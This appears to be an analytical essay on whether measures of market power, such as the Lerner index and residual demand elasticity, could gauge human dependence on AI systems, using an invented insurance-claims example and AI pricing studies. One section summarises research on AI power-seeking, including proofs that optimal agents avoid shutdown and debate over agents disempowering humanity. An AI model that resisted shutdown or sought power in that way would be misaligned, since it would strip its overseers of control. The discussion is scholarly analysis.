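# Economic measures of market power as models for measuring human dependence on AI systems

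## Substitutes, dependence and the measures compared

Market power is the ability of a seller or a buyer to set terms worse for the other side than competition would allow. Economists measure it in several ways, nearly all of which depend on substitutes, meaning anything the other side could turn to instead. A bakery that doubles its prices will keep more of its customers if the nearest other bakery is in another town than if it is across the road.

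People now give AI systems work that they used to do themselves or pay others to do, and some would find it hard to go back. If power over people rests on their lack of alternatives, the tools economists use to measure alternatives might also measure an AI system's power over its users. No established metric does this yet. Measures of market power and formal measures of how much an AI agent can do were developed independently, so any use of the economic measures on AI systems is an adaptation, and each one needs to be checked separately.

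### Power as the other side's dependence

The standard sociological statement of the idea that power rests on a lack of alternatives is *Power-Dependence Relations* (Emerson, 1962). Emerson complained that researchers treated power as a personal trait and ranked the people of a town by it, although the same person may dominate one neighbour and defer to another. He argued that power belongs to the relation between two actors, so saying that someone has power is empty unless one specifies over whom.

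He defined the power of A over B as the amount of resistance on B's part that A could potentially overcome, and set it equal to B's dependence on A:

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

B's dependence on A rises with B's stake in what A helps B get, and falls when B can get the same thing elsewhere. Alternatives that are harder to use reduce dependence less, so a job offer in a distant city frees an employee less than one down the street. Emerson noted that stake and availability closely resemble demand and supply. In one of his examples, a home builder who needs a loan depends on a lender more as he wants the house more, and less as other lenders appear. If one loan agent is the only source of capital for a whole community of builders, that agent has an ordinary monopoly.

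Power in this sense is a potential, so it can be large even when nobody sees it used. It shows only when A demands something that B would rather not do, so a long record of polite service is weak evidence that a supplier has no power. Dependence also runs both ways, since a company that needs its customers' fees depends on them. The difference between the two dependences determines which side dominates. The weaker side can narrow that difference in four ways: by caring less about the goal, finding other sources, giving the stronger side a bigger stake in the relation, or banding together with others so that the stronger side has nowhere else to go.

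Emerson's theory does not include a numerical measure of dependence. He left the question of how stake and availability combine to empirical research, and he declined to give an operational definition, arguing that a concept meant to cover children, lovers and nations cannot have only one. His later exchange theory comes a little closer to a measure. UMSL's teaching page *A More Integrated Exchange Theory* summarises dependence in that theory as the potential cost that an actor will accept within a relationship. Such a cost can sometimes be measured in money.

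His actors are people or groups, but *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) applies the rule to AI systems. The paper argues that when an AI system keeps the record of a person's commitments and preferences, the system can function without the person's memory, while the person increasingly cannot manage without the system's. The dependence side of the equation still seems to apply, since it requires only that people rely on the system. The power side is harder to apply because somebody has to make the demand, and that may be the system, the company that runs it, or a third party who has gained control of it. A measure of dependence therefore indicates how much power there is over a person, but not who holds it.

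### Measures that count an agent's options

AI researchers have mostly gone about measuring power differently. They look at the agent and count, more or less, what it could bring about.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) treats power as the ability to achieve a range of goals and introduces a measure of it called POWER. The agent moves between the states of a simplified world, and each state carries a reward. Its POWER in a given state is how well it could do from there, averaged over randomly drawn reward functions. The formula is POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)], where s is the present state, R(s) its reward, γ the weight on each step relative to the one before, V\* the best total the agent could collect, and E the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the present state, which the agent cannot control, and the fraction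 keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a switched-off agent, which can only stay off, has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. With four such states, its POWER is 4/5.

Empowerment is a measure that does not use rewards. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) introduce it in *Empowerment* with the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own even with no bottle to open, in order to be prepared. The measure treats the link between an agent's actions and what its sensors later register as a communication channel, and empowerment is the capacity of that channel in bits. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) explain in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and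 Capability-Based Human Power* that, in a deterministic world, this capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable courses of events the agent can produce. An agent that can produce four has two bits of empowerment, and an agent whose actions change nothing it can perceive has zero. The measure ignores whether any of those courses is worth having, which is one reason Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, based their metric of human power on attainable goals instead.

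Turner's group used POWER to prove that, under most reward functions, optimal agents keep their options open and so avoid shutdown. Philosophers disagree about how far this result applies to real AI systems. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that an agent can find power useful without pursuing it to the point of disempowering humanity, and that the theorems do not show that agents would go that far. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. He counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes, but he proves that many choices cannot be ranked by power without knowing the agent's goals.

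These disputes concern what agents will do. Option counts have a simpler defect as measures of dependence, which is that they describe the AI system's options rather than those of the people who depend on it. Suppose an AI system can pay an insurance claim, refuse it, hold it or ask for more documents. On the simplest model, its POWER is 4/5 and its empowerment is two bits. If the competing systems close and the last human claims handlers retire, neither figure changes, because the system can still do the same four things. But the insurers can no longer drop it, so by Emerson's rule the power over them has increased, perhaps a great deal. Conversely, giving the system a fifth option raises the figures to 5/6 and about 2.3 bits, even though the insurers remain as free to leave as before.

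Option counting can register the loss of the rivals if the model includes the insurers, because the system can now reach a state in which insurers pay triple the old fee, which it could not reach while they could walk away. But the modeller can add that state only after working out what the insurers would do without the system, which is the thing to be measured. An agent's options also do not necessarily grow as people's shrink. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, reports an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, because it would leave fewer others to interact with.

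Measuring the users instead of the agent helps only if the measure includes their alternatives. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) proposes a Dependency Ratio, which compares the AI's baseline performance with the performance of person and AI together. A ratio near 1 means that the AI dominates the joint result. Someone with five interchangeable AI systems gets the same ratio as someone with only one. Similarly, a taxi driver does all the driving to the airport but has little power over the passenger if other taxis are waiting.

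### Price, marginal cost, elasticity and the outside option

Economists usually begin with prices, because a lack of alternatives tends to show there first. They compare the price with marginal cost, which is the cost of supplying one more unit, such as a month's subscription or the handling of one claim. For an AI system, marginal cost is largely the cost of computing one more answer. It excludes the money spent on training, which is gone whether or not the system produces another answer. Where competition is strong, price tends to fall towards marginal cost, because rivals can undercut any seller who charges much more.

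Elasticity is the percentage change in quantity for a one per cent change in price, given here as a positive number. If a bakery raises its prices by one per cent and sells three per cent fewer loaves, the elasticity is 3. Elasticity is high when customers have close substitutes and low when they have none.

The outside option is the best result a party can get if the relationship ends. Suppose a customer pays $4 for a loaf that is worth $7 to them, and the same loaf would cost $5 at the next bakery, counting the trouble of the walk. The customer gains $3 on each loaf. If the first bakery shut, they would still gain $2 at the other one, so they would lose only $1. That $1 is the customer's dependence on the first baker, and it is also the most the baker could add to the price before the customer left. If the second bakery closes and there is no third, the dependence rises to $3 a loaf, even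 though nothing about the first bakery has changed.

Among measures of market power, only withdrawal measures are meant to measure dependence itself. They add up what users lose when a supplier is removed, either hypothetically or in fact. The other measures capture something that should accompany dependence if the market behaves as the theory assumes, which is quite uncertain for AI systems. The Lerner index is price minus marginal cost, divided by price. Residual demand elasticity describes how many buyers a supplier loses by raising its price, once its rivals have responded. Concentration indices use market shares rather than prices. The best known is the sum of squared shares, which *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, traces to the economist Albert Hirschman in 1945. Monopsony measures deal with the power of buyers, especially employers' power over workers.

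### What a dependence metric must specify

A statement such as "hospitals depend on AI" has no definite size until someone fills in the blanks. There are five of them.

- Who depends. An insurer may be able to replace a claims system within a week while a policyholder waiting for a decision has no say in the matter.
- On which system. Dependence on one product can be slight when dependence on AI systems as a whole is heavy, because the obvious replacement for one AI system is another.
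- For what task. A firm may need a system badly for fraud checks and hardly at all for drafting letters.
- With which substitutes. Human work, older software and doing without all belong on the list, each with its cost and its capacity.
- Over what period. A loss that is ruinous for a day may be tolerable over a year, once people have retrained or a rival has expanded.

Analysts would probably disagree most about which substitutes to count. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, describes a group of people who consulted an AI compulsively, over 40 to more than 300 exchanges, about decisions as small as whether to shower or eat first. Some dismissed therapy or family as useless, and some avoided other support even though the AI recommended it. If a metric counts every available substitute, including a therapist the person refuses to see, that person's dependence may look modest.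 It is severe if the metric counts only substitutes the person would use. The second approach better reflects what would happen if the chatbot disappeared, though the first is more useful to anyone trying to help.

The period matters partly because switching takes time. The memory paper points out that users who cannot move a system's record of them lose their accumulated routines and context when they change providers, so a rival of equal quality may be a poor substitute for the first few months. Over longer periods, the question is whether substitutes could be rebuilt at all. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) holds that delegating authority to AI does not by itself permanently disempower humans, since people may keep effective decision rights, replacement options and institutions able to revise the arrangement. A measure taken on a single day cannot show whether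 those replacement options are temporarily at capacity or permanently lost.

### The claims example

Every measure can be computed from the same invented example. An insurance industry handles 1,000 claims a day, and three AI systems, A, B and C, do all of the work at $1 a claim. The figures are chosen for easy arithmetic.

| Who handles the claims | Claims a day now | Capacity a day | Price per claim |
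|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 600 | 700 | $1 |
| System B | 300 | 350 | $1 |
| System C | 100 | 150 | $1 |
| People | 0 | 200 | $10 |

System A's marginal cost is $0.80 a claim. The people in the last row handle none of the current 1,000 claims, but could take on up to 200 a day if insurers paid $10 for each.

The dependent party is the insurers and their policyholders taken together. The task is handling a claim, and the period is one day. Nobody can enlarge a system or train new staff in that time, so capacities are fixed. The last substitute is to leave a claim unhandled, which does $50 of harm, for example when a damaged roof lets in rain.

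## The Lerner index: price above marginal cost

In 1934 the economist Abba Lerner proposed measuring a seller's market power by the share of its price that lies above marginal cost:

L = (P − MC)/P

Here P is the price and MC the marginal cost. A seller whose rivals force it to charge marginal cost scores 0. One that charges $10 for something that costs $5 to supply scores 0.5, and one with no marginal cost scores 1, the highest possible value. The formula doesn't include buyers' alternatives, which affect the index only through the price the seller chooses.

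### Why the index should follow buyers' alternatives

Take a seller who charges everyone the same price and wants the largest possible profit. To sell one more unit, the seller has to lower the price a little, and the lower price applies to all the units it was selling already. If Q is the number of units sold and dP/dQ is the change in price that goes with one more sale (a negative number), the extra revenue from that sale is

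P + Q × dP/dQ

The seller gains by expanding while this exceeds marginal cost, and by cutting back when it falls short. Profit is therefore greatest where the two are equal:

P + Q × dP/dQ = MC

Rearranging and dividing both sides by P gives

(P − MC)/P = −(Q/P) × dP/dQ

The left side is the Lerner index, L. Elasticity, E, is −(P/Q) × dQ/dP, so the right side is 1/E and L = 1/E.

If a seller has 100 sales at $10 each and faces an elasticity of 2, cutting the price by one per cent, to $9.90, brings two more sales. Revenue rises from $1,000 to $1,009.80, or about $5 for each extra unit. The seller should therefore stay at $10 only if an extra unit costs about $5 to supply. L is then about 0.5, which is one divided by the elasticity, as the rule predicts.

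Because of this rule, the index might indicate dependence. Close substitutes make E high, which makes L low. But the rule holds only for a seller that sets today's price to maximise profit, and many AI companies instead keep prices low in order to grow.

### Estimating the marginal cost of an AI answer

AI companies post their prices, but company accounts don't show marginal cost, because they record what a company spent rather than what one more sale would have cost. Economists often use average cost instead. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026) measures the markups of firms that adopt AI by the ratio of sales to the cost of goods sold. That ratio equals price over marginal cost only if every unit costs the same to supply.

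The accounts of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, show how misleading it can be to use average cost in place of marginal cost. In the second quarter of 2026, the company had revenue of $11.6 billion and compute costs of $5.6 billion (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). If all of that compute were marginal cost, L would be 0.52. However, Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, points out that the compute figures include the cost of training new models as well as serving customers. Lorica's figures also show that early in 2025 the company earned about 40 cents in revenue for every dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure, which gives an index of −1.5 by the same method. The index rose because revenue grew faster than compute costs, and surely not because Anthropic's customers lost most of their alternatives in little more than a year.

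Even an engineer with full access to the machines could not give a single figure for marginal cost. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) shows that the cost of running a model on one's own hardware depends heavily on how many requests are arriving, a factor that public cost calculators ignore. The chips process requests in batches, so one more request costs almost nothing when a batch has room but may require another machine when the batch is full.

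Several researchers have used open-weight models to estimate the marginal cost of closed ones. Developers publish the trained parameters of open-weight models, so any company with enough chips can host them and sell answers. Hosts of the same model sell nearly the same product, so competition should push their prices towards marginal cost. Only the maker of a closed model and its licensed partners can sell it. If it costs about as much to run as an open-weight model, the hosts' price can serve as an estimate of its marginal cost. Prices are usually per million tokens, where a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one.

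*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) applies this reasoning to data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosts and handles just under one per cent of the market. Sixteen hosts offered the open model DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. In the summer of 2025, the average price per million tokens, weighted by use, was $1.86 for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap after matching models by measured capability, and puts open models at about 90 per cent cheaper.

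Other estimates concern single models. *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* (2025), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, fitted a line to the lowest price any host charged for each of several open models. On that line, a million tokens cost $0.03 plus $0.02 for every ten billion parameters in the model. Applied to the rumoured size of OpenAI's original GPT-4, the line suggests that the model sold at about 18 times marginal cost. Lines fitted to the prices of two more expensive hosts suggest 2 and 4.5 times. MIRI's final estimate was between 1 and 10 times. Alderson, in *no it doesnt cost anthropic 5k per claude code user*, compared Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, with open models he judged to be of similar size and found that hosts charged roughly a tenth as much for the open models.

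| Closed model and source | Price per million tokens | Estimated marginal cost | Implied Lerner index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average closed model, summer 2025 (Nagle and Yue) | $1.86 | $0.23 | 0.88 |
| Original GPT-4, 2023 (MIRI) | $37.50 | $3.75 to $37.50 | 0 to 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, output tokens (Alderson) | $25.00 | $2.34 | 0.91 |

The GPT-4 row covers nearly the whole range of the index, which reflects how uncertain the method is. Companies keep the sizes of their closed models secret, so matching them to open ones involves guesswork. The hosts' prices also vary more than the theory predicts. When MIRI looked, the cheapest host of one Llama model charged $0.20 per million tokens and the most expensive charged $2.90. The cheapest hosts may be losing money to win customers, and some offer popular models free. If elasticities for a given model at a given host are only just above one,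 as Demirer and colleagues estimate, Lerner's rule implies that even the hosts' prices are far above marginal cost.

Still, only a very large error in the estimate of marginal cost would bring the index for closed models near zero. If the true marginal cost in Nagle and Yue's comparison were three times the open price, L would be 0.63.

It is less clear what a high index means for dependence. Nagle and Yue found that many users stayed with closed models even when an open one was cheaper and scored better on standard tests. Qwen 235B, for instance, outscored GPT-4.1 on graduate-level science questions at about a tenth of the price, but was used far less. Switching takes little effort on OpenRouter, so these users may value something the tests miss, distrust unfamiliar suppliers, or not have looked for alternatives. If GPT-4.1 had vanished, many of them could have moved to Qwen and lost little,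 despite the large markup they had been paying.

### Training costs and falling prices

A high index does not imply high profits either. Suppose a company spends $1 billion training a model that will produce 10 billion answers, each costing one cent to compute. At a price of one cent it never gets the $1 billion back. To break even it has to charge 11 cents, which gives L = 0.91.

Real margins vary just as widely depending on which costs one includes. Lorica puts Anthropic's operating margin in the second quarter of 2026 at 8 per cent, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an adjusted figure of 11 per cent for the third. The headline figure in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* (Palazzolo, 2026) is 85 per cent, presumably because it leaves out most of the costs that operating margins include.

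Customers pay eleven times the cost of the next answer whether the difference funds training or dividends, but training costs also affect their alternatives. A rival with an equally good model has its own $1 billion to recover, so it will probably charge about 11 cents as well. Customers could then switch between the two companies at almost no loss, even though both companies had a Lerner index of 0.91. The high index would reflect the cost of making such models and would show very little about dependence on either supplier.

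Whether a cost counts as marginal can also depend on a contract. Anthropic has signed compute deals worth $630 billion, and Tully reports that 70 per cent of that sum is non-cancellable, so the company pays whether or not it uses the capacity. While some of that capacity sits idle, one more answer costs Anthropic little beyond what it already owes, and L is close to 1. If the company had rented the same chips by the hour, the rent would count as marginal cost and L would be lower, with no change for any customer. The classification also depends on the period considered. Training is a fixed cost over a day, but over two years it is part of the cost of keeping customers. Lorica reports that models released in the six months before September 2026 brought in more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

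The Lerner index (L) can rise while prices fall, because it depends on marginal cost as well as price. If a price falls from $1.00 to $0.20 while marginal cost falls from $0.50 to $0.05, L rises from 0.50 to 0.75. The OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* includes a quality-adjusted price index for language models, which fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026. That is good evidence of competition, and the number of developers offering the best available performance for some price rose from two to eight in three years. But without data on marginal cost, the fall in prices doesn't show whether the Lerner index fell too.

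Cheaper tokens do not always make a task cheaper either. For an insurer, the useful price is the price of handling a claim. The OECD warns that AI agents, which work through a job in many steps, use far more tokens per task, so the effective cost of using AI may be rising. Buyers have also moved to better models as they appeared. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of matching 2023's best performance fell about a thousandfold, while the average price paid per token stayed roughly constant.

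### The power that system A does not use

In the claims example, system A charges $1 a claim and has a marginal cost of $0.80, so

L = (1.00 − 0.80)/1.00 = 0.20

Insurers cannot easily leave A, because systems B and C have room for only 50 more claims a day each. If A raised its price while B and C stayed at $1, insurers would move 100 claims and find nobody to take the rest for less than $10. A would keep 500 claims at any price up to $10. Above $10, people would take 200 of them, and insurers would pay A up to $50 for each of the remaining 300, because leaving a claim unhandled does $50 of harm. Applying Lerner's rule as if $1 were A's most profitable price would give an elasticity of 5 and wrongly suggest that insurers can leave quite easily.

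| A's price per claim | Claims A handles a day | A's daily profit before fixed costs | Lerner index |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 600 | $120 | 0.20 |
| $1.01 | 500 | $105 | 0.21 |
| Just under $10 | 500 | About $4,600 | 0.92 |
| Just under $50 | 300 | About $14,760 | 0.98 |

A one-cent price increase loses money, so a seller that tried only small increases would think it had little market power. But raising the price to just under $50 multiplies A's daily profit by more than 120.

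A might hold back because its contracts fix the price for a year, a regulator is watching, or its managers expect a sudden increase to attract new rivals. In each case the index stays at 0.20, because it measures only the power A uses at today's price, not all the power it holds. Emerson's definition of power concerns what A could get if it tried, so by that definition 0.20 is far too low. The same score could also be too high. If B had room for another 600 claims a day, A would lose all its business if it raised its price by one cent, but its index today would still be 0.20.

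### Free and subsidised services

The Lerner index reflects dependence even less well when a company sells below cost. As the price approaches zero, the index falls without limit, and for a free service it is undefined because the formula divides by price. Yet people may organize their working day around a free service.

Subscriptions create a related problem, since heavy and light users pay the same fee. Alderson examined a press report that a user on a $200 monthly plan for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could consume $5,000 of compute. He argued that $5,000 is what the usage would cost at Anthropic's pay-as-you-go prices, and that serving the heaviest users actually costs perhaps $500. On that estimate the index for such a user is (200 − 500)/200, or −1.5. A developer with average usage costs about $18 a month to serve, which gives an index of 0.91 on the same plan. The heavy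 user therefore gets a much lower score, despite probably being more dependent on the tool.

The subsidy may be larger elsewhere. The research firm SemiAnalysis bought every subscription that OpenAI and Anthropic sell, and Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* reports that a $200 ChatGPT plan could yield up to $14,000 of usage at pay-as-you-go prices. If serving that usage cost a tenth of that amount, or $1,400, the index would be −6.

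Low prices can reduce the alternatives to a system. Suppose system A cuts its price to $0.60 a claim and loses 20 cents on each one. Its index drops to −0.33. After a year, the insurers see no point in keeping human handlers on call for 200 claims a day, and the handlers find other work. B and C keep all their capacity. If A now raises its price to just under $50, it keeps 500 claims a day instead of 300 and makes about $24,600 a day. The index fell over the year even though the insurers became considerably more dependent on A. MIRI notes that young companies commonly run at a loss to gain market share and raise prices later, so this sequence is plausible.

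A seller can also make a steady profit with an index of zero. *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*, by Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, works out which contracts earn a seller of AI models the most when its customers value the service differently. In its model, buyers commit to spending a set amount and then draw on that budget at token prices equal to marginal cost. Putting those token prices into Lerner's formula would show no market power. System A could do much the same by charging the insurers $120 a day plus $0.80 a claim. It would collect the same $600 for 600 claims, but its index per claim would fall from 0.20 to zero. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* describes several such plans, including prepaid credits and minimum monthly spends, and predicts that profit-seeking firms will use them. An analyst could divide a customer's whole bill by the number of claims,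 but the result would vary with each customer's usage, so many AI services have no single P to observe.

### Replacing the price with other terms

Users of free services often give the provider something other than money. Attention is the easiest of these to include in the index because advertisers put a price on it. An analyst can use advertising revenue per user as P and compute the index as usual. Tunguz, in *ad supported ai works*, estimates that one advertisement every 90 seconds could cover the computing costs of a free AI service, provided the chips stay busy.

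Users also give up data, put up with errors and let the system make decisions they used to make. Economists have no established index for terms like these. One could try keeping Lerner's formula but redefining its inputs. P would become the worst terms users would accept before leaving, and marginal cost would become the terms that even a supplier under full competition could not avoid. Those unavoidable terms would be the data the system needs to handle one more claim, such as the policy number and photographs of the roof, the error rate that remains after every check worth paying for, and the decisions users must hand over for the service to work.

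Using the worst acceptable terms has the advantage of including power that a supplier holds but does not use. It also exposes a weakness of the ratio, which cannot exceed 1 and so changes little when dependence is heaviest. The worst price that insurers would accept from A is just under $10 when people are available and just under $50 when they are not, but the index rises only from 0.92 to 0.98.

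An index based on error rates instead of money depends on whether we count errors or correct decisions. Suppose B and C have no room for a claim, but a person could handle it without mistakes for $10. A charges $1, and a wrong decision does $50 of harm. Insurers would then accept A until its errors cost them $9 a claim, which happens at 18 errors per 100 claims. If no supplier could get below 2 errors per 100, the index is (18 − 2)/18, or 0.89. If we count correct decisions instead, the best achievable number is 98 and the worst acceptable is 82, so the shortfall is 16 out of 98, or 0.16, even though the insurers' situation is the same. Prices avoid this problem because dollars measure both what the buyer gives up and what the seller spends, and nobody disputes where zero is.

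Data and decisions are harder to measure. A street address and a medical diagnosis are each one item on a form, but there is no obvious rule for how many addresses a diagnosis is worth. Handing over 600 verdicts might count as 600 decisions, or as the single decision to let A decide. Giving up a decision may not even be a loss, since insurers hire A to make decisions for them, whereas every buyer would rather pay less.

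Combining the three kinds of term into one number would require exchange rates between them. The most natural way to get these is to ask users how much money they would want in return for accepting each one. The answers would depend partly on users' wealth and would miss harm to other people, such as policyholders who suffer from errors their insurer tolerates. But an analyst who has those sums has little reason to put them back into Lerner's ratio. If an insurer would accept $9 of extra errors on a claim before turning to a person, that $9 is already what losing A would cost it on that claim.

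## Residual demand elasticity: how many users leave when terms worsen

With the Lerner index, an analyst infers buyers' alternatives from a seller's price. A more direct approach is to estimate how many buyers the seller would lose if it charged more. That number depends on rivals as well as buyers, because buyers can leave only if another seller can serve them. Residual demand, the demand left for one seller after its rivals have responded to its price, accounts for both.

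### The dominant-firm formula

Suppose one large supplier, A, sets the price, and smaller rivals then sell as much as they find worthwhile at that price. If buyers want D units in total and the rivals supply R, A sells what remains:

Q = D − R

When the price rises, A loses sales because some buyers give up the product and because rivals expand:

dQ/dP = dD/dP − dR/dP

Multiplying both sides by −P/Q turns these slopes into elasticities. If S is A's share of the market, Q/D, the result is

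E = m/S + r × (1 − S)/S

Here E is the elasticity of A's residual demand and m is the elasticity of demand in the whole market. The rivals' elasticity of supply, r, is the percentage by which their output grows when the price rises by one per cent.

The economist William Landes and the legal scholar Richard Posner brought this formula into American antitrust debate in *Market Power in Antitrust Cases* (1981). Courts often inferred market power from a large market share, but the formula implies that a share means little without the two elasticities. A supplier with 60 per cent of the market has little power over its customers if rivals can expand easily, but a great deal if rivals have no spare capacity and buyers cannot do without the product.

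In the claims example, S is 0.6. The market elasticity is 0, because insurers would pay up to $50 rather than leave a claim unhandled. The Lerner calculation assumed that B and C would fill their spare capacity at $1. Suppose instead that each extra claim costs them slightly more to handle than the one before, so that they take on 30 more claims a day for every one per cent rise in price. That is 7.5 per cent of the 400 they handle now, so r is 7.5 and

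E = 0/0.6 + 7.5 × 0.4/0.6 = 5

This matches A's Lerner index of 0.20, but it holds only for small price rises. A rise of about 3.3 per cent uses up B and C's spare capacity of 100 claims. Beyond that point, r and E are both 0.

| Rise in A's price | Claims that leave A | Average percentage lost per 1% rise | A's daily profit before fixed costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | $120 |
| 1% | 30 | 5.0 | About $120 |
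| 3.3% | 100 | 5.0 | About $117 |
| 5% | 100 | 3.3 | $125 |
| 50% | 100 | 0.33 | $350 |
| 800% | 100 | 0.02 | $4,100 |

A four per cent price increase restores A's profit to $120, and every further cent adds $5 a day. The elasticity is very high at $10, where people become competitive, then returns to zero until the price reaches $50.

No single elasticity describes A's position, so an analyst has to choose the size of the price rise carefully. The 1984 US merger guidelines used a 5 per cent rise lasting a year, and defined a market as a group of products whose only seller could profitably raise the price by that much. By that test, system A is a market by itself, because its profit rises to $125. With a 3 per cent rise it would not be, although the insurers have the same alternatives in both cases.

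### Estimating residual demand from one firm's costs

Analysts can rarely observe how each rival would respond to a price rise. The economists Jonathan Baker and Timothy Bresnahan developed a method that works without this information. Baker (1987), in *Why Price Correlations Do Not Define Antitrust Markets*, explains it as an experiment in which only one firm's costs rise, which gives that firm a reason to charge more that its rivals don't have. The firm has some market power if it can raise its price, and none if competition forces it to absorb the whole increase in costs. The slope of its residual demand is the resulting change in quantity divided by the change in price.

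Suppose a new tax on A's data centre leads A to raise its price from $1.00 to $1.01, and its volume falls from 600 claims to 570. The elasticity is then 5. A tax on all three systems would not give the same information, because B and C would have their own reasons to raise prices.

The method can distinguish between firms with similar market shares. Baker and Bresnahan applied it to data on American brewing from 1962 to 1982 and found that Pabst had almost no control over its price, while Coors, with a similar national share, had a good deal.

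Baker argues that correlations between two products' prices contain little or no useful information about whether the products are substitutes. Car and truck prices may both follow interest rates even if hardly any buyer would swap one for the other. AI companies rely on similar chips, so their prices could fall together for a similar reason. Capacity limits make price correlations even less reliable, because a rival already at capacity can match a price increase without taking any customers. If A charged $9, systems B and C could also charge $9. The three prices would be perfectly correlated, but the insurers would have no cheaper system to switch to.

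A more basic difficulty with closed AI models is that their prices rarely change. Demirer and colleagues found that most stay at their launch price permanently. Weighted by usage, prices changed in 0.9 per cent of weekly observations for closed models, compared with 10.5 per cent for open-weight models. A company can respond to higher costs by tightening usage limits or slowing its service, neither of which appears in price data.

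### Diversion ratios: where the leavers go

Elasticity counts the customers who leave. A diversion ratio gives the share of them who go to a particular alternative:

diversion from A to B = B's gain in sales / A's loss in sales

If A raises its price by 3.3 per cent, B and C gain 50 claims each, so each has a diversion ratio of 0.5 and people have a ratio of 0. But if A disappears, B and C each take a twelfth of its 600 claims, people take a third, and half go unhandled. Diversion after a small price rise therefore poorly predicts where users would go in an emergency. For dependence on AI in general, the most important ratio is from AI to everything else.

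Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025) uses launches of new language models on OpenRouter to provide early evidence on diversion. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell at once, while usage of the leading rivals did not visibly change. Demirer and colleagues later found that the old model's loss nearly matched the new one's gain. By contrast, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash grew very quickly without clearly reducing usage of other models, presumably because users gave it work they had not previously given to AI.

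A launch shows where users go when something better appears, but they might go elsewhere if their current system got worse. Even so, the Claude result suggests that two models from one company can be excellent substitutes for each other and still give users no protection against that company.

Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, estimated how much usage moves between open-weight and closed models when prices change. When one product's price rose by one per cent, usage of another product of the same type rose by 0.126 per cent on average, compared with 0.008 per cent for a product of the other type. Lisk chose the open/closed divide in advance, so the method could not have found a stronger divide elsewhere, such as between coding models and models for conversation. Still, the result fits Nagle and Yue's finding that many users stay with closed models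 when cheaper open ones score just as well.

### Elasticities for language models

Three recent studies use OpenRouter data to estimate how usage responds to price. Their estimates are quite different, mainly because the studies compare different prices.

Demirer and colleagues compared hosts that sell the same open-weight model, using 32,539 daily observations. A simple comparison across all models gave an elasticity of 0.55. That figure is too low because better models tend to have both higher prices and more users. Comparing hosts of the same model raised it to 1.08, and also controlling for each host's lasting advantages and each model's daily changes raised it to 1.11.

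This elasticity is surprisingly low for sellers of an almost identical product. Hosts do differ somewhat in speed and reliability, and busy hosts may have little capacity left for new customers. The figure may still overstate how attentive users are, because OpenRouter's software chooses the host for many requests, partly on price. It also measures only willingness to leave a host. Leaving the model, or giving up AI for the task, is a larger step, and Demirer and colleagues expect demand for AI as a whole to be considerably less elastic.

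*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, compared prices and usage across models. A 10 per cent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more usage, which implies an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about 13 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash and had more usage. But the models differ in quality, so this correlation cannot show what would happen if Anthropic raised the price of Claude.

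Lisk followed prices over 27 weeks, from August 2025 to February 2026. Each model's price barely changed, so Lisk grouped 53 models into 20 products, such as one company's flagship models or its cheap ones. A product's average price did change, though partly because users shifted between the models in it. Lisk used the number and quality of competing products to separate the effect of price from other influences on demand.

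The resulting elasticity of 0.78 depends on an assumed market size, because OpenRouter's records do not include customers who bought elsewhere or decided against using a model. Lisk assumed that the whole potential market was twice the observed usage. The elasticity is 1.10 if the market is 1.5 times observed usage, and 1.21 if it is 2.5 times. At three times, the model gives the implausible result that customers buy more when prices rise.

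| Study | Prices compared | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | Hosts of the same open-weight model | 1.08 to 1.11 |
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Different models | 0.05 to 0.07 |
| Lisk | 20 groups of models over time | 0.78, or 1.10 to 1.21 with other market sizes |

It matters a good deal whether the true elasticity is above or below one. Suppose a seller makes 100 sales at $10 and faces an elasticity of 0.78. If it raises the price to $11, it loses about 7 sales, so its revenue rises from $1,000 to about $1,023, and it has fewer customers to serve. It can keep increasing its profit by raising the price until the elasticity is at least one. Lerner's rule also implies this, since an elasticity of 0.78 would require an index of 1.28, and the index cannot exceed 1 unless marginal cost is negative.

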